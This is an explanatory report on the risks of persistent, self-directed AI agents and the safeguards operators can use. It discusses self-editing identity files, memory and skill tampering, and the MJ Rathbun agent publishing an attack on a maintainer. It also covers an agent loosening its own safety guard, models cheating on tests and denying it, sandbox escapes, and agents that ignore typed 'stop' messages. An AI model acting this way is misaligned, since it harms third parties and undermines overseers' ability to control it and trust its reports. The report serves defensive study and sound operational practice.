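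In a simulated customer-service job, a single event caused most of the damage. The agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, and an operator checking it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its rate of unsafe answers had jumped.

Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise a workflow, the order in which a system of agents makes its model calls, over 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. In the best version, the model wrote three answers and then chose among them. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this design looks harmless. The choosing step tended to select more detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most harmful.

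In the tool tests, each agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could write and save a tool for it. It then got a similar task with a trap, such as an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because the saved tool was flawed or the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

Models that retrained their own weights also became less safe, even when their self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. Reminding the coding agent to treat memories as reference material rather than rules worked somewhat better, raising its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and recovering about a quarter of the drop.

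Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. In ten customer-service cases, the models had a history in which a shortcut, such as an unrequested refund, had always earned good ratings. Ten of the 11 took unsafe actions in at least 90% of these cases, and almost none did without the history. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took none either way. The experimenters wrote the histories themselves, so the test shows how models react to a misleading memory, not how often an agent would form one. In the tool test, between 24% and 56% of cases ended unsafely. Liu and colleagues contrast this with zero before the agents could save tools, but their measure counts only accidents with saved tools, so the earlier figure was almost certain to be zero.

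### Restoring the file does not restore the agent

An operator who discovers a bad self-edit will probably restore the previous version. Tallam tested whether that fixes the problem. The edit to the agent's self-description replaced instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty with instructions to be brief and decisive. GPT-4.1-mini answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch on incomplete information, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers.

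| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Formed under the edit | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Formed under the edit | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description left 68% of the change in place ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). A reviewer who opened the file would have read the description of the careful agent, but the agent's answers were still largely those of the decisive one.

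The study is very small, with five tasks and models from one company. It also lacks an important comparison with an agent that served the same users under its original description. Those users rewarded speed and confidence, so the memories from serving them might have made the agent just as decisive without the edit.

Tallam ran a second test with two models and ten tasks, measuring how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's. After the description was restored, about 78% of the change remained in one model and 80% in the other. But this time the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers that no agent had written and that were unrelated to either description, so they alone may have altered the answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration, probably in part because it imitated the short examples in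 its memory. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of any change to the context.

The experiments do show, more narrowly, that an identity file doesn't determine behaviour on its own. An operator who restores one should also check the notes written since it was edited. If the harness dates the notes, the operator can set aside all those from that period, but the agent will lose any useful facts it recorded in them.

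### What agents write about themselves

The experimenters made these edits. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) recorded the edits that agents chose to make themselves. They put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent dies when its water runs out. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy that it could revise whenever it had accumulated enough important memories to trigger a period of reflection.

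Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." These additions may not reflect growing self-knowledge, because the prompt asked each agent to compare its two profiles and decide whether it had changed, which encourages it to report a change. Ng and colleagues measured only the text of the profiles, not whether the agents kept to the boundaries they added.

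Counting edits can also mislead. In one run, the characters designed to be ruthless gained nine boundaries between them, but the net gain in boundaries that protected anyone else was one, so the raw count would overstate any moral improvement.

Agents also rarely revised their profiles. In a separate set of runs, only 8 of 75 agents did so, partly because the runs were short and many agents died before they had enough memories to reflect on. Still, keeping both profiles is a good idea for real harnesses, because anyone can see how far an agent's description of itself has moved from the one it was given. An OpenClaw identity file allows this comparison only if the operator keeps a copy of the original.

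Liu and colleagues watched OpenClaw agents edit their identity files over 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some models readily rewrote their files, while weaker ones read the posts without making changes. Agents whose files began with strict security rules mostly left those files unchanged. The researchers then gave one heavily edited file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive instructions. The number of successful attacks fell from 1 to 0 for one model, and from 7 to 4, 11 to 10 and 16 to 10 for the others.

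So self-editing doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the forum, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed security. An agent that reads warnings about scams may well write itself a rule against them. The researchers' test couldn't detect other kinds of change, such as an agent becoming more quarrelsome.

### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

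That month, another OpenClaw agent showed that a quarrelsome identity file can lead to a public attack on a person. The agent, MJ Rathbun, had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python graphing library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. An attack of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's blog, followed later by an apology. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's analysis, written after the agent's operator came forward anonymously.

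The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, fix them and submit the changes. It also managed its own scheduled reminders and wrote a blog about its work, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages. It ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies. The operator's messages were typically five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

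The operator also published the agent's identity file, which the agent was allowed to edit ("This file is yours to evolve"). The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it instructed the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The file also included the rule "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, but described everything else as fair game.

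Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The timing supports the first explanation. The code submission, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and long posts appeared faster than a person could have produced them. However, the anonymous operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those hours, and published no logs that would rule this out. Shambaugh knew the evidence well but could not check the operator's story.

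Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote the combative lines. Some look human because they contain spelling mistakes that language models rarely make, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and the reference to the "1st ammendment" in the line on free speech. Other lines read like typical AI prose, and OpenClaw's default file includes text inviting the agent to edit it. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had been added or changed, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. But the operator had a reason to play down their own part, and the line on free speech is one of the most human-looking. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added to them.

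The agent's own account of its identity file doesn't settle who wrote it: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." A model that reads its identity file afresh in each session has no memory of writing it, so it needs a note to know whether it did.

The file included an instruction to tell the user about any change, but nothing in it made the agent comply. If the harness had kept a history of changes, Shambaugh could have looked up who added "Don't stand down", and when. The harness in *Prime Agent* (2026) keeps such a history. It applies an agent's edits only between turns, records what prompted each edit and what the edit should achieve, and keeps earlier versions so that a person can restore them. The agent can add to its basic prompt but can't rewrite it.

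Shambaugh thinks that exactly who wrote the lines makes little difference to the people such agents may attack. It does matter to someone designing a harness. If the operator wrote the lines, the remedy is to review the identity file before launch. If the agent wrote them, that review would have found nothing, and the operator would have needed to see each later edit before it took effect.

### Audel's repair and Audel's guard

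Audel's 48-minute repair of its recall process, which was meant to bring related memories into its thoughts, shows how well self-editing can work. The process was written to read each new thought from a named setting, but nothing in the system ever filled in that setting, and the thoughts were arriving by a different route. Audel suspected this, confirmed it by searching its whole codebase, and checked its other background processes for the same mistake. Its first edit to the file failed without an error message, but Audel noticed, made the edit again, and tested the process from end to end. Nobody had asked for the repair or approved it in advance, and Laude later adopted it in the main version of Headlong.

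Laude lets the agent copy its code, change and run the copy, and then either merge the result or discard it. Audel works in its own copy, and Laude has merged more than 50 of Audel's changes into the main version. A person decides what to merge, so a bad change can affect Audel without spreading to other people's agents.

A harder case is the guard that Laude added after Audel's three accidental stops. Two of the stops happened during an experiment with a second identity Audel had created, and the third happened while Audel was putting the recall process into operation. Two days after Laude added the guard, Audel was running its tests unprompted when one of them hung. It traced the fault to the guard, which blocked attempts to stop any agent's service on the machine, not just Audel's. Audel narrowed the guard to cover only its own service, looked for the same error elsewhere and committed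 the change, which Laude also accepted.

The edit was correct by Laude's description of what the guard was for. It also let Audel stop other agents again. Laude calls such stops legitimate, but a broad guard might have been a sensible precaution, because Audel had already shut down the wrong service three times. Someone with authority over the machine has to decide whether Audel should have that power, since it can't be determined by reading the code.

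There is a good case for letting an agent repair its own safeguards. Soares and colleagues' description of a corrigible agent includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. People may also switch off a safeguard altogether if it annoys them by blocking legitimate commands. Audel found a fault that its makers had missed, and it left in place the protection against stopping itself.

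An agent is more likely to notice some of a guard's faults than others. Suppose a guard blocks ten harmless commands and allows ten harmful ones. Each blocked command interrupts the agent's work and produces an error, so the agent investigates and fixes the guard. The harmful commands run without an error, so nothing prompts the agent to look. After a series of correct repairs, each of which loosened the guard, it blocks no harmless commands and still allows the same ten harmful ones. This can happen without any bad intention, and a reviewer who checks each repair separately would find nothing to object to.

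A mistaken repair would also look much like a correct one, because either would make the guard block less and come with a plausible explanation from the agent that the guard restrains. Tests help only if somebody other than the agent chose them. In Self-Harness, the agent could edit certain parts of its harness, but not the test tasks or the rule for accepting an edit. Audel's guard had no such protection because Audel had full access to its machine, which is not how Headlong normally runs.

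An agent can still write the repair if the old guard stays in force until a person approves the new one. The delay would have done Laude little harm, since a person could have stopped the other agents in the meantime. Laude doesn't say whether Audel was already running with the narrower guard when somebody first read the change. If it was, the reviewer could reverse Audel's decision only after it had taken effect.

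## Permissions, approvals and stopping

Audel could loosen its own guard because it had full access to its machine. To make a limit hold, an operator has to put it where the agent can't edit it and have a program enforce it. A limit that exists only as text works only as long as the model follows it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks with instructions not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, which a test machine with no internet access would have prevented regardless of the prompt.

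Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer. Such a user can ask for any file, but the operating system checks each request and refuses those outside the user's rights. In an agent, the harness has to make these checks. In all four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the part that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the part that processed incoming text, so anyone who subverted the text-processing part could probably get past the file controls.

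### Small faults over many runs

Such limits matter more for a persistent agent than for one that does a single task, because a persistent agent has many more chances to go wrong. If each run has an independent chance p of a serious fault, then:

```
chance of at least one fault in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If p is 0.8%, an agent with 48 heartbeats a day would have a 32% chance of at least one fault on the first day (1 − 0.992⁴⁸) and a 54% chance within two days. The table also shows two lower rates.

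| Chance of a fault per run | Within a day | Within a week | Within 30 days | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 32% | 93% | Over 99.9% | 1.8 days |
| 0.1% | 5% | 29% | 76% | 14 days |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 13% | 144 days |

To keep the chance below 5% for a whole year, the agent could go wrong no more than about once in 340,000 runs.

This illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. Gray Swan wrote its 25 scenarios as tests, not as a sample of ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. An agent has no comparable opportunity on a heartbeat when it finds nothing to do. The rate is also an average, so 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean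 cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and in none of the others. An operator whose agent never met that situation would see no faults. The 0.8% is also not a rate for OpenAI's dots, which launched on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

Real faults are probably not independent either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. An agent that rereads its own successful shortcuts could be affected similarly, though Vaid did not test this. If faults cluster but their average rate stays the same, an agent is less likely to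 have any in a given week and more likely to have several. At 0.8%, the expected number is still 0.008 × 17,520, or about 140 a year.

Most of those 140 might do little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and classes 3.4% of them as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may not bother to post about trivial faults, so 3.4% is a weak estimate. If 3.4% of this agent's faults were severe, it would have an even chance of a severe fault after about 54 days, compared with 1.8 days for a fault of any kind.

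The expected harm is roughly the number of runs, times the chance of a fault in each, times the damage a fault can do. A better model or prompt makes a fault less likely. Most limits that operators can set reduce the damage, and a few cap the number of runs.

### What the agent can reach

| Limit | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A separate machine or container | Damage to the operator's other files and programs | Harm through accounts the agent can use from there |
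| Accounts of its own | Confusion over whether the agent or a person acted | Misuse of the agent's own accounts |
| Narrow, expiring access | Use of an old permission for a new purpose | Misuse while the permission lasts |
| A spending cap | An unlimited bill for model calls | Harmful acts that cost very little |
| Approval for acts that are hard to reverse | Mistakes that a person spots in time | Mistakes that the person waves through |
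| A log | A fault that nobody can trace afterwards | The fault itself |
| A pause command | New runs | Work already under way elsewhere |
| A full stop | Any further activity on the machine | The effects of earlier acts |

When the container software Docker is available, Headlong runs the agent's commands inside a container by default. A container is a closed compartment in which a program can reach only the files and connections it has been given. Laude explains that the agent can then access only the folders the operator has attached and use only the credentials the operator has supplied. If Docker is missing, the installer stops and asks for explicit approval, because the commands would run with all the user's rights.

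A user who runs the language model on the same computer as the agent's container has to let the container reach the model, and Laude warns that the usual way of doing this also exposes the computer's other services to the agent's code. Containers and other sandboxes can also fail outright. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox that was meant to keep them offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

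Laude runs Audel without a container, on a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value. The damage Audel can do is limited to that machine and the credentials on it, which are a key for calling the language model and some tokens for the chat services. But those tokens let Audel message the whole team. Isolating the machine can't stop an agent from insulting a colleague or repeating a confidence, which is one reason Laude advises operators not to give an agent sensitive secrets. If an agent must use a password, the harness can fill it in when it is needed and keep it out of the model's context.

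An operator can give an agent its own accounts and access to one shared folder, as they would a new colleague, instead of giving it their password. The agent's messages then carry its own name, and the operator can close its accounts without losing their own. If an agent works through a person's email account, its mistakes go out in that person's name. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a mixture of the two approaches, in which each dot has its own computer but works in the apps its user chooses to connect.

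According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents that a company's staff build and share, what an agent can reach depends on the permissions in each source system, the rights granted to each app, the connections an administrator has switched on and how the agent signs in. An employee who has checked only one of these may be quite wrong about the agent's overall access.

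Permissions also accumulate over time. Suppose the maintainer of a software repository lets an agent publish a new version in March, and nothing reminds anyone to withdraw the permission. In September the agent adopts the goal of tidying up old releases and still has the right to publish and delete them. A permission that expired after a week, without automatic renewal, would have prevented this, though the agent would have had to ask again in September.

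A spending cap is the easiest limit to set, since the company that sells the model calls can enforce it. Audel costs $24 to $48 on a quiet day, so a cap of $60 a day would leave some room for extra work and still stop a runaway loop the same day. But the number of tokens an agent uses has almost nothing to do with how much harm it does. It might delete a customer database with one short command, yet need thousands of calls to search carefully for a fault. A cap can also cut the agent off halfway through a delicate job.

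### Instructions that outlast the message

A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same context window. It can usually tell them apart, but nothing guarantees that it will, so someone who plants an instruction in a web page or an email may get the agent to follow it. In a chatbot without memory, the damage ends with the conversation, but an agent that keeps files may write the instruction into its notes, which the harness then loads into later runs. All four agents in Pirch and colleagues' study mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context.

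*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent takes harmful actions before and after someone tampers with its stored files. The study used a live OpenClaw agent with real email, payment and file access, and 12 scenarios in which it might leak private data or do something irreversible. Four models were tested, first with clean files and then after tampering with the agent's memory, its identity and instruction files, or its skills. With clean files, the agent took the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average. The rate rose to 74.4% after tampering with memory, 68.3% with skills and 64.3% with identity files. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10.0% to an average of 44.2%.

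These results show that a better model is only part of the remedy. Experts designed the attacks by hand, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Wang and colleagues then tried three safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable of the four models after tampering. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the agent took the harmful action.

| Added safeguard | Clean files | Memory altered | Identity altered | Skills altered |
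|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts in its memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Safety principles in its instruction file | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| A checklist before each act | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The checklist, which covers points such as the user's intent and whether the act is reversible, did best by a wide margin. It helped only if the harness loaded it at the start of the session, because the agent did not consult it otherwise. It helped much less against altered skills. A skill can include program code that runs without the model reading it, so the model's own checks miss the harmful step. Operators need to inspect skills before installing them and confine whatever the skills run. Pirch and colleagues mention that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026 alone.

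A fourth safeguard was an instruction to the agent to be wary of changing its memory and identity files and to wait for its owner's approval. The share of malicious changes the agent accepted fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate changes it made, such as noting a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. An owner could presumably have approved the legitimate ones, though they would then have to answer frequent requests. An operator can reduce these requests by letting the agent write ordinary notes freely in one place, keeping standing instructions in another that only a person can change, and saving dated copies of both.

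The experiment's scoring also depends on that owner. Wang and colleagues counted a case as harmful only if the agent acted without asking. If it paused for confirmation, they counted the defence as successful, even though a real owner might have approved the action.

### Approval, and the people who give it

According to OpenAI, users define what a dot may do on its own and can add preferences as Custom Rules, and the software runs a separate check before a dot acts. Workspace agents need a person's approval by default before they write or change anything, although the agent's author can alter that. Many people will keep defaults like these. In December 2026 OpenAI switched dots on by default for companies with a ChatGPT Enterprise plan, whose employees may never open the settings.

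A person can only catch a mistake that appears on the approval screen. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, such as "send Maria the revised quote", the person can approve the message without seeing that the quote is missing a zero. The harness should show the exact recipient, amount and text, and then allow only that action. An approval that also covers the agent's later actions is a permission, and should have an expiry date like any other.

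Even with a good screen, people who get many requests tend to start approving them unread, which is known as approval fatigue. This habit is reasonable for the approver. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day and 0.8% of them are bad. The approver then sees one bad request in every 125, or about one every three days. Reading each request for a minute takes about two hours per mistake caught, while approving everything unread is right 99.2% of the time. Improving the agent makes the habit worse, because at a rate of 0.08% the approver would go about a month between mistakes.

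Even experts can trust an agent too much. Summer Yue, the safety director who lost her emails, had first tested her agent on a small inbox. This was a sensible precaution, but it also gave her a reason to trust the agent with a much larger inbox. Experienced users may also stop approving each action and instead watch the agent work, ready to interrupt. This is probably a better use of their attention when actions are easy to undo, but it fails when the agent keeps working while they sleep. A harness can hold irreversible actions until morning and let everything else proceed.

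A separate check can also reduce the approver's workload by sending them only the doubtful requests. Take 1,000 requests, 8 of them bad, and suppose for illustration that the check flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones.

```
bad requests flagged  = 0.90 × 8    =  7.2
good requests flagged = 0.05 × 992  = 49.6
requests for a person = 7.2 + 49.6  = about 57
bad requests missed   = 8 − 7.2     =  0.8
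```

The person now reads 57 requests instead of 1,000, and about one in eight is bad, so reading them is worth the effort. An approver who received all 1,000 and read only a fifth of them carefully would miss six or seven of the eight bad requests.

That calculation assumes that the check and the agent make different mistakes. If the check is the same model reading the same context, a planted instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other. The check is safer if it is given only the proposed act and the operator's rules, but it will then flag more legitimate requests because it lacks the background that would explain the unusual ones.

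### Logs that the agent does not write

An operator who was asleep while the agent ran has to learn what happened from the records, and the agent's own report is a poor record. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The harness should therefore write the log itself, recording each tool call and its result as it happens, and send a copy to a machine that the agent can't reach. OpenAI includes this kind of visibility, which it calls observability, among its safeguards for the persistent agents it runs internally, along with sandboxing, automatic review and a distinct identity for each agent.

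Nobody can keep reading complete logs for long. Audel's repair of its recall process took 48 minutes and produced 343 log lines, of which Laude needed only 15 to explain what happened. A full day at that rate would produce about 10,000 lines. Logs are most useful for answering specific questions, such as who changed a file on Tuesday, and for random checks. An operator might pick five runs a week and compare the logged actions with the agent's summary. Logs can also leak information that the other limits protect, so Headlong's bug-reporting command removes access keys from the log before anyone shares it.

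Operators should be cautious about letting an agent reread the log of its own faults. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. They could see from the record that the cheat had failed, but also how to do it. Operators could avoid this by keeping the full account for people and giving the agent a short correction, though the agent may then have too little detail to learn from the mistake.

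### Pausing and stopping

A real stop command goes to the harness or the machine and works regardless of the model's response. Typing "stop" into a chat only sends the agent a message. A Headlong agent may choose not to respond, and Yue's agent went on deleting after several such messages.

Headlong has both a pause command and a panic button that ends all its processes. A pause keeps the agent's memory and plans intact, so operators can use it whenever something looks odd. Work still piles up during a pause, however. If the agent resumes after a week and answers every message in turn, it may confirm a meeting that has already happened, so the harness should mark old events as old.

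The panic button is quick and needs no diagnosis, but it also shuts down any properly working agents on the same machine. Even then, some of the agent's work may continue. Laude's suggested container settings restart the container after a crash, though not after a person deliberately stops it. An agent may also have started a job on a rented server, scheduled an email for Friday or sent a request for help to another company's agent. These can continue after the shutdown because they aren't processes on the agent's own machine.

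A full stop for a persistent agent therefore takes several steps:

1. Withdraw its credentials, so that a process nobody has found can no longer use its accounts.
2. End its processes, along with any program that would restart them.
3. Cancel its timers, scheduled messages and jobs on other machines.
4. Copy the log and the agent's files before anyone repairs or deletes them.
5. Go through its recent acts for anything that still needs correcting, such as a false statement on a public page.

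Withdrawing credentials first can interrupt the agent halfway through a transfer between two accounts. For most agents, that is less of a worry than a process that keeps working unseen. Where it isn't, the operator needs to decide beforehand which jobs the agent may finish, since this is hard to decide well in an emergency.

### When nobody answers for the agent

All these steps need somebody with access to the machine and the accounts. One person often has both, and that person may go on holiday, change jobs or lose interest. A persistent agent keeps running as long as the bills are paid. The simplest precaution is to give a second person the stop command and tell them when to use it.

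An organisation can let anyone on the team pause the agent but allow only the operator to restart it or change its permissions, because a needless pause usually wastes a few hours of work, while failing to pause the agent may mean losing a database. If stopping the agent would itself be dangerous, as with one that watches for faults in a hospital's computers, a pause should switch the job to a person or a simpler program.

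Expiring credentials cut off an agent's access even when nobody is left to shut it down. If an operator has to renew them every week, an abandoned agent that runs every half hour will have at most 336 more runs before it loses all access. A person must renew the credentials deliberately, because an agent that could renew its own could keep its access indefinitely.

None of this helps if the operator is present but unwilling to stop the agent. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who left the agent running after it attacked a software maintainer, would presumably have renewed any credentials that expired. Giving the agent its own accounts and an isolated machine was good practice for protecting the operator's files, but it also helped keep the operator anonymous.

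Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer, had no command to stop the agent. Outsiders like him have to ask a company that supplies something the agent needs. The site where it posts can suspend its account, a hosting company can shut down its machine, and the seller of the model can cancel its key, but each of these removes only one part of what the agent uses. MJ Rathbun used models from several companies, so losing one would not have stopped it, and it ran on a machine that outsiders could not easily trace. An agent whose model runs on its operator's own computer needs no seller. Headlong supports this without an access key, which removes both the spending cap and the company that could have cut the agent off.

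Giving outsiders a stronger right to stop agents would invite abuse. A company could repeatedly report a competitor's agent, and a maintainer's critics could use complaints to shut down useful work. Ending a suspension once a named person takes responsibility for the agent would limit this harm, because an honest operator could restore it in minutes. An anonymous operator would have to identify themselves to get the agent back. But each site can impose this rule only on its own pages, so the agent could keep working elsewhere.

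## Why organisations hesitate

### What organisations run today

Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but mostly for work that somebody has assigned. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40% reported scaling agents beyond pilots in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

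Use within any one department is much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, among all respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey also defined agents broadly, as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. An agent that fixes a login page when told to would count, so the 40% doesn't measure the use of agents that set their own goals.

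Companies that sell agent software publish higher figures. In a CrewAI survey of 500 executives, 65% said their organisations already used agents, and all planned to expand their use (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). OutSystems put the share using agents "in some capacity" at 96%, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl*, though that wording could include an organisation where one programmer has a coding assistant.

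Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, looked more closely at how much freedom such agents have. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 47% it took fewer than five.

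Sixteen of the 20 teams laid out the order of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from health insurers always looks up the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't do anything else. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automatic checks on every change before it reached the real system.

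Figures on how many agents are allowed to start work unasked are much harder to find, and step limits are a poor substitute. An agent that ran every half-hour, took four steps and left a draft for approval would fall in the most restricted group by step limit, even if it had chosen the task itself.

Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and concentrated on systems that had reached users. Their study finished in November 2025, the month OpenClaw first appeared, so today's agents probably run for longer. The reason for restricting agents' autonomy may have changed less. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The respondents were engineers, and a company's lawyers might well rank these in the reverse order.

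### Unclear value

A team that automates an existing job can measure the time saved by timing the job before and after. Most respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey wanted this kind of gain. 80% wanted higher productivity, and only 12% wanted to reduce risk, a benefit that takes longer to show. When an agent picks its own task, the team has no earlier time to compare with because nobody was doing the task before.

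Laude has difficulty measuring Audel's value and judges it mostly by impression. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks, so they can't measure whether an agent remembers something useful from last month or chooses good projects. Laude has accepted 50-odd changes from Audel, which is some evidence of value. But those changes were to Headlong, Audel's own harness, and a company that doesn't develop harnesses has little use for an agent that improves its own.

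A short trial can also miss the most valuable finds. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each week of spotting a problem worth $5,000 that nobody else would have caught. On average, that is worth $100 a week. But a 12-week trial has a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of finding no such problem, which would make the agent look worthless. If the trial does find one, the agent appears to be worth at least $417 a week. Both estimates are far from $100, and the company would need years of data, or many agents, to get close.

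Company accounts offer little clear evidence either. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year before. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 80% of organisations reported a measurable return. These findings can both be true, since a project can save measurable hours without changing a whole company's profit, but Anthropic sells the models and so has a commercial interest in the result.

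A company could still run a fairer test than Laude's. It could let the agent start its own work in alternate months, then ask staff to rate all the finished work without telling them which pieces were the agent's idea. The hours staff spent reading and rejecting suggestions would count against the agent. The agent's memory would carry over between months and blur the comparison, but a rough measurement would be more useful than an impression.

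### Open-ended cost

About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had limited their use of AI. However, most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described running costs as negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors and engineers whose time their agents saved. Those agents had defined jobs, so a team could divide the bill by the number of jobs and compare the result with a salary. A team can't do this for a self-directed agent, because it has no defined jobs to count. The agent may also spend a week on a project that turns out to be useless, and the waste will be hard to spot because each call will look like work.

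Reviewing an agent's work can cost as much as the tokens it uses. Audel's tokens cost $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. It produced roughly 25 accepted changes a week, and if an engineer paid $80 an hour spent ten minutes reviewing each, that would add about $333 a week. Reviewing the changes that Laude turned down would add more.

An organisation that fears a runaway bill can set a spending cap, but the agent can still waste everything under the cap. Treating the agent's free time as a research budget is more sensible. The company decides how much money it can afford to lose, limits how many unrequested items staff must read, and reviews both limits after six months.

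### Who answers for an act nobody ordered

In February 2026 the computer science student Jack Luo found that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on an experimental dating platform and was screening matches. He had set it up to explore its abilities and connect to sites for agents, but had never told it to find him a date. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

A company could end up in Luo's position, with more money at stake. For example, an agent that tracks office supplies might conclude that the staff need better chairs and order 500, and the supplier would expect the company to pay for them.

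The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others, but the American definition of agency doesn't fit language models. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes that definition, which requires the agent to agree to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. A language model is not a legal person and cannot agree to anything.

That does not get the company out of paying. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that principals usually try to escape liability by arguing either that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. The second argument fails if the principal's conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software, since the company configured the agent, gave it credentials and presented it to the public. A court can treat the agent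 as the company's instrument, much like an online order form, and hold the company to the contract without deciding whether software can be a legal agent.

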